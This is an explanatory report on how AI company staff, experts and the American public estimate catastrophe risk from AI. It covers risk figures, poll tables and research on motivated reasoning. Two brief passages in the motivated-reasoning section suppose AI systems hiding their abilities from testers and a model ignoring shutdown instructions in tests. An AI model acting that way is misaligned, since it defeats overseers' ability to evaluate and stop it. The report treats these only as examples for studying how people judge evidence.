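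More staff spoke out at the end of the month, in videos collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes several of them. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave no number and said it was anybody's guess whether the result would be "curing cancer or losing every job or maybe all dead". By then Amodei had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman had agreed with him, although both of their companies released new models that month.

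### Three numbers that answer different questions

| Person | Probability | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given |

Amodei gave his figure to Axios in 2025. It is the top of the 10–25% range that the treaty proposal attributes to him. His figure is the highest of the three, but he may not be the most worried, because the figures don't all cover the same outcomes. Someone who gives extinction within ten years a 12% chance, later extinction 3%, and another disaster, such as permanent dictatorship, 10% could sincerely make all three statements in the table. Someone who gives extinction 2% and other disasters 23% could agree with Amodei and consider Hubinger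 and Nanda far too gloomy. Averaging the three figures would also be meaningless because "more than" and "at least" set no upper limit.

Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to ESPAI's median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control. But Hubinger's claim is much stronger, because the ESPAI question has no deadline and includes futures in which humanity survives. A researcher who answered 10% to that question might give only a 1% chance of extinction within ten years. Hubinger's estimate is also high compared with those in LEAP. The median LEAP expert gave a 5% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Hubinger gives more than twice that probability to a worse outcome, with a deadline 14 years earlier.

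Other well-known people in the industry are even less specific. Axios reports that Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, has put the risk as high as 20%, again without a date. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board during the week of Coxon's resignation, wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence unless alignment methods become more reliable before anyone builds it. He didn't say how likely he thinks companies are to go ahead without better alignment, so readers can't work out an overall risk from his conditional forecast.

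### Are senior staff more worried?

Marks also wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, the most concerned employees are also the ones who know most about unreleased models and company plans. It would also count against the idea that the fear comes mainly from impressionable newcomers. Coxon's remark about executives who are more frightened in private gives Marks's claim some support.

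But Marks gave no figures, and he works in safety research, so the senior people he knows best are probably more worried than those who run sales or data centres. Even if senior staff are more worried overall, greater knowledge may not be the cause. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most worried about safety, so its first recruits may have been unusually worried when they joined, and early recruits tend to end up in senior jobs.

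Suppose a company has 200 early employees, 60% of whom are worried, and 1,800 later employees, 30% of whom are worried. Early employees hold 80 of the 100 senior posts. Then 54% of senior staff are worried (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%), compared with 32% of everyone else, even though nobody changed their opinion when they were promoted.

Many senior people signed the July letter, but without knowing how many senior and junior employees each company has, nobody can tell which group was more likely to sign. A staff survey could compare the two groups' views if it asked about risk and recorded each person's rank, team and year of joining.

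### Builders who are less worried

*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* names Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, as a sceptic about existential risk. But LeCun agreed to the Asilomar Principles, an earlier set of guidelines for AI development that leaders of AI companies also supported. This is another reason not to infer how likely people think a risk is from what they sign.

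Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also offer reasons for hope. According to Nolan, they argue that more powerful models mostly follow their users' intentions better, and they hope such models will help make their successors safe. They accept that a powerful model can do more harm when it goes wrong. These arguments could support a low estimate of the risk, but Amodei is hopeful and still gives a high one, 25%.

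ESPAI provides some evidence that there are less worried people in industry. Its industry respondents gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or disempowerment. However, the survey counts any company whose researchers publish at the main conferences as industry, and the answers date from 2023.

People at AI companies who are less worried get little attention. An engineer who puts the risk at 0.5% has no reason to resign over it or record a video about it, and newspapers would be unlikely to report her estimate if she announced it.

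### The survey that nobody has published

No published survey has asked a representative sample of staff at several leading AI companies how likely they think a catastrophe is. Sacher and colleagues surveyed many employees of one company but did not ask about catastrophe, and Karger and colleagues surveyed staff at several companies about the economy. LEAP asks about catastrophe, but its expert medians combine answers from people in the AI industry with those from economists, academics and policy specialists. McClain and colleagues also surveyed AI experts in general.

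Coxon, Hubinger and Marks wrote about what "the people building AI", "we" or "AI developers" believe. As insiders, they have some idea of their colleagues' views. VandeHei and Allen talked to dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and also found them increasingly frightened. But insiders and reporters hear most from people who want to talk about the danger. Hubinger, Marks and Nanda work on AI safety, and people who choose that field tend to be more worried than other researchers, as the attendees at the Summit on Existential Security were.

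Suppose the leading companies employ 10,000 people in total. If 5% of them think catastrophe has at least a 10% chance of happening, there are 500 worried employees, and if 60% do, there are 6,000. A journalist could easily find ten of them to quote in either case, and the articles would look much the same.

Other worried employees may stay quiet because they fear the consequences. The Hill reported that in 2024 a group of 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Six of them withheld their names. Published quotations could therefore overstate or understate how worried the workforce is.

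A useful survey would invite everyone at several companies, or a random sample of them, to answer anonymously. An outside organisation would run it, publish each company's response rate, and use ESPAI's wording so that readers could compare the employees' answers with those of other researchers. Most of this would take little work. Anthropic's August poll reached 1,334 people across every department, and one more question would have shown whether Hubinger's "we" meant most of the company or mainly the people who work on safety.

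## What the public says, and why it differs from experts

Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in 2026 and found far more people negative about it than positive, whereas most AI researchers expect more good than harm. But in forecasts of the probability that AI will cause a deadly or very costly event, the experts' figure is nearly twice the public's. No published survey represents what AI company staff think about catastrophe.

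### American opinion in late 2026

Pew Research Center (2026) asks adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It varies the order of the first two answers so that neither benefits from always being listed first. In June, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

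Other pollsters ask about effects instead of feelings. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), people judged whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports views on AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered AI's effect on people's own day-to-day lives. The last column of the table excludes people who didn't take a side.

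| Poll in 2026 | Negative | Positive | Both equally | Positive share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June: feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% | 15% |
| Gallup, May: harm and good in general | 39% | 9% | 52% | 19% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July: impact on the country | 39% | 18% | 35% | 32% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September: harm and good in daily life | 53% | 34% | not reported | 39% |

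Many people choose a middle answer when a poll offers one, and the positive share is highest in the poll that doesn't. But the last column still ranges from 15% to 39%, so the subject of the question matters too. People seem more hopeful about their own lives than about society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February about the next twenty years. 16% expected a positive impact on society and 40% a negative one, while 23% expected a positive impact on themselves and 31% a negative one.

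Members of the public who feel strongly about AI are mostly negative about it. Roser cites an October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Job loss is the most common of the worries that pollsters can phrase as a plain prediction. In the Gallup poll, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years. Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs within twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, and another 14% weren't sure. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), which set no time limit, 65% expected a decrease and 18% an increase.

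Most people would also like AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

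### A level total that hides large shifts

Pew has asked about concern and excitement since 2021, which makes its question the best record of how opinion has changed. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
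| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. Part of the rise since 2021 may come from the question's wording. Roser notes that Pew's first version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. These harmless examples may have reassured some people.

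The national share of people mainly concerned about AI has stayed at about 52% since 2023, but young adults have become more concerned and people in their fifties and early sixties less so. The political parties have also changed places. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the two were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). In 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned, a swing of about 22 points since 2023.

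Members of both parties saw the same technology improve over those years, so the technology alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president in January 2025 may explain part of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%.

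The party gap varies by question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which relies on an opt-in panel, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. Still, no more than about one person in ten in either party feels mainly excited.

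Americans are also more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries with which Pew compared the United States (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Most people in those countries aren't AI experts either, so a lack of expertise alone doesn't explain why Americans are so concerned.

### Why "concerned" is not a probability

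Quinnipiac asked in its September poll, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The 73% in the headlines combines the first two groups.

Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, which is a fair inference because people seldom worry about things they consider impossible. But as with ESPAI's questions about concern, the answers don't show how likely people think extinction is, because concern also depends on how bad an outcome would be. Someone who gives extinction one chance in a thousand could be very concerned. Another person might give it a 20% chance and tick "not so concerned" because they expect it to happen long after their death, or because they see nothing they could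 do about it.

The words "could potentially" make it even easier for people to express concern about something they think is very unlikely. When researchers have asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer has ranged from about 15% to 1 in 30 million, partly depending on the format. Quinnipiac's 73% is consistent with either median.

Many people may have been thinking of humans misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so many evidently fear both.

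The poll came out at the end of a month in which AI researchers publicly warned of human extinction. There are no earlier answers to the survival question, so nobody can tell how much those warnings raised the 73%. The warnings seem to have had little effect on people's judgement of AI in everyday life, since 55% expected it to do more harm than good there in March and 53% did in September.

Individual answers are less steady than such totals suggest. The Annenberg researchers asked largely the same people about AI's impact on the country in early spring and again in the summer. The negative share was 42% the first time and 39% the second, a difference that chance could explain. But the correlation between people's two answers was only 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match, so the spring answers could predict only about two fifths (0.64 squared) of the variation in the summer ones. Some people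 must have changed their minds in opposite directions, and others probably had no firm opinion and picked a nearby answer each time.

### Two surveys of experts and the public

To compare experts with the public, researchers need to ask both the same question. McClain and colleagues did this in 2024, asking about AI's impact on the United States over the next twenty years. LEAP's organisers asked about the same subject and period in spring 2026.

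| Expected impact on the US over 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, McClain and colleagues | 56% | not asked | 17% |
| Positive, Forecasting Research Institute | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |

The two expert figures nearly match, but the second public figure, LEAP's 42%, is two and a half times the first, 17%. The passage of time can't explain this gap, because the American public became more negative between the two surveys. LEAP's figure is the unusual one, since the 17% agrees well with other polls based on random samples: 18% in the Annenberg poll of summer 2026, and the 16% who told Pew in February 2026 that AI would be good for society.

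Different answer options might explain the difference between Pew's results and LEAP's. Pew's respondents could choose "equally positive and negative", as 33% of the public did, or "not sure", as 16% did. Excluding those people raises the positive share of the public from 17% to 33% (17 ÷ 52), but it also raises the experts' share from 56% to 79% (56 ÷ 71), far above the 57.5% in LEAP. If LEAP's question had no middle answer, its experts must have been much more pessimistic than Pew's.

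It probably did have one. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't list the options, but it gives results for a related question about whether AI will make people better or worse at making difficult decisions. Of the public, 36.9% said better and 39% said worse. The other 24% chose neither, so that question must have offered another answer.

The difference more likely comes from who was sampled. Pew's panel is a random sample, whereas LEAP's public consists largely of people who had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies on CloudResearch Connect, an online platform for research participants. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to match the American population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. These weights don't correct for the sample's interest in long online forecasting exercises, and people who enjoy such exercises may well be more comfortable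 with new technology than other Americans.

The Annenberg poll suggests how much that could matter. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected it to be good for the country, compared with 9% of those who hadn't used it at all. Even the heavy users were well below LEAP's 42%, so LEAP's public must differ from most Americans in other ways too. One difference may be that they have had more practice thinking about AI. Murphy and colleagues found that the median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each of the first three surveys. At that pace, a participant would have spent more than three hours thinking about AI's future before the eighth wave.

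So 17% is the better estimate of what Americans think. LEAP's public participants are more useful for comparison with LEAP's experts, because both groups saw the same definitions and background data. The gap between the two groups was 15.5 points, compared with 39 in Pew's survey. The smaller gap may be closer to what would remain if ordinary people studied the question.

### More hopeful and more worried about accidents

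In LEAP's surveys, experts are more hopeful than the public about AI's overall effect, but they also think a serious disaster is more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the median member of the public gave 35%.

These answers are compatible because "good overall" doesn't mean "safe". In 1920, someone could have been almost certain that an aircraft accident would one day kill fifty people and still expected aviation to do far more good than harm. Fifty deaths over 25 years is a small number compared with the lives a useful medical technology could save in one year.

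People who expect AI to be more powerful will give higher probabilities to both very good and very bad results. Suppose Maya and Tom disagree only about whether AI will change the world a lot. Maya gives this an 84% chance and Tom gives it 30%. Both think that if it does, AI has a 70% chance of causing a major harm event and an 80% chance of producing a cure for a common cancer. If it doesn't, they put those chances at 20% and 10%.

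| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Major harm event | 0.84 × 70% + 0.16 × 20% = 62% | 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 20% = 35% |
| Cancer cure | 0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 10% = 69% | 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 10% = 31% |

The inputs are invented and chosen to match LEAP's medians for harm. They show that Maya can give both outcomes about twice the probability Tom does without being more hopeful or fearful than he is about any given level of AI.

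If this explanation is right, groups that expect more from AI should give higher figures for both good and harm. LEAP's results mostly fit this prediction.

| LEAP, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive impact on the US | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |
| Median probability of a major harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Median year in which AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
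| Average importance of AI by 2040 on Silver's ten-level scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The public comes last in every row, expecting the least good, the least harm, the slowest progress and the least important technology. The superforecasters fit this pattern less well, because they expect more good, more harm and faster progress on software than the experts do, but rank AI's importance slightly lower. Averages for three groups can't settle the matter. A stronger test would check whether, within each group, the people who expect the most capable AI also give the highest probabilities of both benefit and harm.

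The Pew survey provides some further support. Experts were less likely than the public to say that good and bad would balance out, or that they didn't know, and they weren't always more hopeful. 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected AI to harm elections, while 62% of experts and 33% of the public expected it to reduce the number of truck driving jobs. Experts may have taken sides more often because they were more confident in their answers or because they expected larger effects.

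One result seems to point in the opposite direction. In a Pew survey, McClain and colleagues found that 35% of the public but only 20% of experts thought AI was likely to cause "major harm to humans" over the next twenty years. This 35% is a share of people, whereas the public's 35% in LEAP is a median probability, so the match is a coincidence. Pew also didn't define major harm. A worried parent might count lost jobs or lonely children, while an engineer might think of something close to a global disaster. LEAP set a definite, fairly low threshold, so an expert could expect an accident with 50 deaths by 2050 and still tell Pew that major harm to humans is unlikely. LEAP's more hopeful public sample may also have given a lower probability than a random sample would.

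### Why experts expect the good to outweigh the harm

Expecting larger effects from AI explains why experts give high probabilities to both extremes, but not why they expect more good than harm. They are more hopeful than the public mainly in a few areas. The next table shows the percentage in Pew's survey who expected a positive effect over twenty years.

| Area | Experts | Public | Difference in points |
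|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| News | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

Experts and the public disagree about AI's effects on work, money and medicine but hardly at all about its effects on news and elections, so experts aren't more positive about AI on every topic. In LEAP, too, 72.7% of experts but only 48.6% of the public thought AI will make people better at solving problems, while similar shares of each group (68.4% and 66.7%) thought it will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

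Lack of familiarity with AI seems to explain only a small part of the gap between the public and experts. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to have a positive impact on society, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. Even if everyone in the country had heard a lot and answered accordingly, the public's figure would be 20%, far below the experts' 56%. Americans have also become more familiar with AI without becoming more hopeful. The share who have heard a lot about it rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026. In Gallup's polls, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a single year, while more people described themselves as knowledgeable. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group and are the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

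This evidence concerns everyday familiarity with AI, which is far from knowing how to build a model. Annenberg's heavy users come closer to the experts, but 29% of them expected a good effect on the country and 29% a bad one. Some of them presumably use AI often because they already liked it. Carelessness doesn't explain the public's lower expectations of AI progress either. Murphy and colleagues compared members of LEAP's public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected more progress.

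Personal stakes seem to explain some of the difference between experts and the public. An AI expert is likely to gain from the technology's success, while many other workers fear for their wages. Gottfried and colleagues found that 34% of people with upper incomes expected AI to be good for them personally and 24% expected it to be bad. Among people with lower incomes, 17% expected it to be good for them and 32% bad. In Pew's paired survey, 39% of experts and 64% of the public expected fewer jobs overall within twenty years, although 73% of each group expected fewer cashiers. Experts seem more confident that new jobs will replace those lost.

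Fear for one's own job is a weaker explanation. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 29% were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried, at 44%, compared with 29% of adults under 30. Yet 53% of the under-30s expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 47% of those aged 30 to 49. Among people over 65, most of whom don't work, 8% feared for their jobs and 32% expected AI to be bad for the country. Many people must therefore be thinking of their children, their neighbours or dangers unrelated to work.

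We can test in a similar way whether self-interest explains the experts' optimism. If they were hopeful mainly because their salaries depend on AI, those in business should be much more positive than those at universities. McClain and colleagues found a gap of only eight points, with 63% of the experts in business and 55% of those at universities expecting a positive effect. This doesn't rule out self-interest, since academics can also profit from AI through grants and consulting. But the academics were still more than three times as likely as the public to expect a positive effect.

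People who distrust whoever controls a powerful technology have good reason to expect harm from it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The parties' shifts since 2024 fit this explanation, because Democrats grew more concerned about AI as they lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. But partisans may have changed both answers out of a general dislike of the other side's president. Groups with more trust also aren't necessarily hopeful. Republicans now trust both government and companies on AI more than Democrats do, but only 19% of them expect AI to have a positive impact on society, while 37% expect a negative one.

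Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women did, so female experts were still considerably more hopeful than men in the general public. About three quarters of the experts must have been men, because 0.74 × 63% + 0.26 × 36% gives the overall 56%. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would have been 49.5%, so the shortage of women accounts for six or seven points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public.

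People who think a technology will do harm are less likely to make it their career, which may explain part of the remaining difference between experts and the public. The choice of experts can also change the result. In late 2023, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked a differently chosen group of experts about AI's effects by 2040. Of these experts, 70% expected more harm than good for wealth inequality, 67% for politics and elections, and 54% for basic human rights. Even so, they were less worried than the public about employment and schools. Experts and the public also disagreed about work in Pew's survey, so this disagreement doesn't seem to depend on which experts answer.

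## Motivated reasoning: what it is, how it is detected and whom it affects

Nearly everyone who judges the risk from AI has something to gain or lose from the answer. Staff at AI companies often own shares in them, safety researchers depend on grants for reducing the danger, and many other workers fear for their wages. People can therefore accuse those who disagree with them of believing what suits them. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when the conclusion people want to reach affects how they weigh the evidence. Experiments show that it happens, but their results differ on how strong it is. People with different interests may also give different answers for reasons unrelated to their wishes.

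### How a wish shapes a conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes between accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they find one. They feel objective because they don't notice that they have used only part of what they know.

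Suppose Ravi, an engineer at an AI company, wants to believe that the company's next model is safe. His wish can affect his conclusion in three steps.

1. **Selective search.** He remembers the safety tests that the last model passed more easily than those it failed. Kunda's own example is a student who hopes to do well and recalls past successes more readily than failures.
2. **Uneven scrutiny.** He checks a worrying test result for mistakes and accepts a reassuring one as it stands.
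3. **Stopping when satisfied.** He reads until he has a good enough case. If half of all test reports are reassuring, and he reads a second only when the first is worrying, he will have a reassuring report to cite 75% of the time.

Some psychologists think the third step explains most of the effect, because people follow much the same line of thought and differ in where they stop. Kunda thinks wishes can also change which facts and rules people use.

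On her account, a strong argument often forces people to accept an unwelcome conclusion, so wishes influence belief most where the evidence is thin. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, suggest that people are also more careful when they expect someone to check their answer. Both restraints are weak for a forecast of human extinction by 2100. Intelligence doesn't reliably protect people from motivated reasoning. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), a study of how people judge political news, found that people with higher cognitive ability showed more of it on some topics. It also found more motivated reasoning on complex topics.

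### Other reasons for the same answers

A gap between two groups with different interests can have at least four causes.

| Cause | Example | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | An engineer joins an AI company and sincerely comes to think the risk is lower | Estimates change after people acquire a stake, and anonymous answers match public ones |
| Strategic statements | A chief executive believes 20% and tells investors 2% | Anonymous answers differ from public ones, and the tone changes with the audience |
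| Choice of job | A worried student goes into safety research | The gap exists before anyone is hired and doesn't grow afterwards |
| Different prior beliefs | One person starts at 0.1% and another at 20% | The same evidence multiplies both people's odds by a similar factor |

Most surveys of AI risk question each person once, so they can't distinguish these causes. Safety specialists gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or disempowerment, which any of the four causes could explain.

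A match between what people want and what they expect doesn't show that the wish caused the expectation. Krizan and Windschitl cite a study of the 1932 American presidential election, in which 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. Their hopes may have raised their expectations, but some voters may have backed the man who looked likely to win, and others may have known something about a candidate that made him seem both better and more electable. Similarly, people who expect AI to do great good have a reason to work on it, so they may have been optimistic before anyone paid them to do so.

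Experimenters can rule out most of these alternatives by assigning the interest at random.

### Predicting a judge's award

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their collaborators randomly assigned people to the role of plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of case material and predicted how much of the $100,000 claim a judge had awarded after reading those pages. The judge had awarded $30,560. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff report in *Creating Convergence* (1997) that plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

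Nobody chose a side to fit an existing belief. The researchers rewarded accurate predictions, which gave people a reason to answer honestly, but in one version the reward was only a dollar and may not have stopped everyone from exaggerating before a negotiation.

That version also varied when people learned their side. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) reports that one group knew its side before reading the case, while the other read the case and predicted the award first, then learned its side just before negotiating. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise a fair estimate afterwards. The pairs who knew their sides from the start did settle less often.

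Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment. They too found fewer settlements among people who knew their side while reading, but the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. They call the replication a success because the results went in the same direction. The direction of the bias is therefore more certain than its size. In their data, the whole effect came from how people weighed the legal arguments, which corresponds to the second of Ravi's steps.

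*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. It reviews a field study in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which groups made a fair comparison for their negotiations. People who argue about AI face a similar choice. A sceptic can compare AI with earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, while a worried person can compare it with the arrival of humans, which wiped out many other species. Either can pick the comparison that suits them and then reason from it without making a mistake.

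### Does wanting something make it seem likelier?

In the lawsuit experiments, each side was preparing to argue its case, whereas a forecaster may only hope that something happens. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, searched for experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they couldn't control, and found only 30.

In the typical experiment, people learn what share of a deck of cards is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, then predict whether the next card will be marked. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money, and rewards for accuracy don't usually remove the effect. But the effect disappears when researchers ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. Krizan and Windschitl think people guess in the hopeful direction, and that someone who has just heard that 40% of the cards are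 marked doesn't need to guess the probability.

Only seven of the experiments concerned events such as competitions and share prices, whose outcomes don't depend on pure chance. Wanting an outcome raised its stated probability on average, but the results varied widely. These experiments are the closest to AI forecasting, but seven are too few to show when the bias appears. Later evidence suggests that the bias can last even when people get feedback, which forecasters of AI catastrophe do not. Massey et al. (2011) studied football fans who predicted results over several months. According to the summary quoted by Bownds (2011), fans rated the results they wanted as more likely, and were as optimistic after four months of feedback as after four weeks.

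If wishful thinking were the main bias in judgements about AI, nearly everyone would underestimate the risk, since hardly anyone wants to die. But wanting an outcome can also make people think it less likely, because some prepare for disappointment or fear tempting fate. Krizan and Windschitl describe a hypothesis that people mistake their excitement about an outcome for a sign that it is likely. That would raise estimates of both welcome and dreaded outcomes, so a person who thinks about AI all day might overestimate the chances of both utopia and extinction.

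### Separating motives from prior beliefs

Many studies of political bias show people the same research with its conclusion switched, or attribute the same information to different parties. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that these designs change other things along with the motive. Switching the conclusion changes how welcome it is, but also how plausible it seems to someone who already has a view.

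Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems routinely hide their abilities from testers, and has no preference about whether this is true. She thinks there is a 50% chance that a new study is sound and reports the truth, and a 50% chance that it is worthless and its result is as random as a coin toss.

- If the study reports that they do hide their abilities, the chance that it is sound is (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 17%.
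- If it reports that they don't, the chance is (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 64%.

She trusts the study almost four times as much when it agrees with her, although she has no motive. A sceptic who dismisses an alarming safety test may be reasoning in the same way, and so may a worried researcher who dismisses a reassuring one.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way around this problem. About 1,000 Americans took part online.

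1. Each person answered a factual question, for example about crime or refugees, with a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low.
2. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came either from a source that was always right or from one that was always wrong, and they weren't told which.
3. They judged how likely it was that the message came from the accurate source.

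Participants had just called "higher" and "lower" equally likely, so neither message gave them any information about the source, and someone without a motive should trust both equally. Participants thought messages that suited their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the accurate source than messages that didn't. The effect appeared clearly on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. On neutral topics, trust fell between the levels for messages that suited their party and messages that didn't. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new people and got the same main results.

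This is good evidence that motives can distort reasoning independently of prior beliefs, but the distortion is moderate. If trust averaged 50%, a 9-point gap would mean 54.5% trust in welcome messages and 45.5% in unwelcome ones.

These experiments on lawsuits, card games, sport and party politics show that people can reason this way, but not how much any group does so about AI. Researchers could apply Thaler's design directly to AI. They could ask safety specialists and company engineers to guess how often a certain model ignored shutdown instructions in tests, then tell each person that the true figure is higher or lower than their guess. If the specialists trusted "higher" more and the engineers trusted "lower" more, differences in prior belief couldn't explain the pattern.

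### Who wants which answer

For most groups, plausible motives point in both directions.

| Group | Reasons to believe the risk is low | Reasons to believe it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Builders, the staff and leaders of AI companies | Pay, and the wish to think their work does good | A dangerous product is also a powerful one, and they feel important |
| Safety researchers | The wish to live, and to think their work succeeds | Funding, status and friends who share the worry |
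| Sceptics | A public record of calling the fear exaggerated | The fear of having ignored a real danger |
| The public | Hope for their own jobs and families | Anger at a technology that may take their jobs |

People who are paid to build AI have an obvious motive to believe it will go well, but the effect of that motive is hard to find in the surveys. In ESPAI, the median risk estimate was the same for researchers in industry and at universities, and in Pew's survey, experts in business were only somewhat more hopeful than academics. These comparisons are evidence against a large bias that affects only industry, but they can't show that builders are unbiased, because opposing motives could cancel out.

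Leaders with similar commercial interests also say very different things about AI risk, so profit alone can't explain both the warnings and the dismissals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, compares what companies say about extreme risks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, often discusses these risks. Sundar Pichai, who runs its parent company Google, told a summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be "missing out". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S."

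Builders also differ from football fans because they can affect the result. Krizan and Windschitl excluded such cases from their review, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so become more likely to win. An executive determined to make AI safe can reasonably expect less danger for that reason. Any bias would lie in overestimating how much the company's efforts can achieve.

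Safety researchers would lose grants and perhaps their profession if the danger from AI proved imaginary. Many also belong to a community centered on that danger, so they could lose friends by changing their minds. But most of them chose the field because they were already worried, and many could earn far more at an AI company. Their high estimates are therefore weak evidence of how much their jobs have changed their beliefs.

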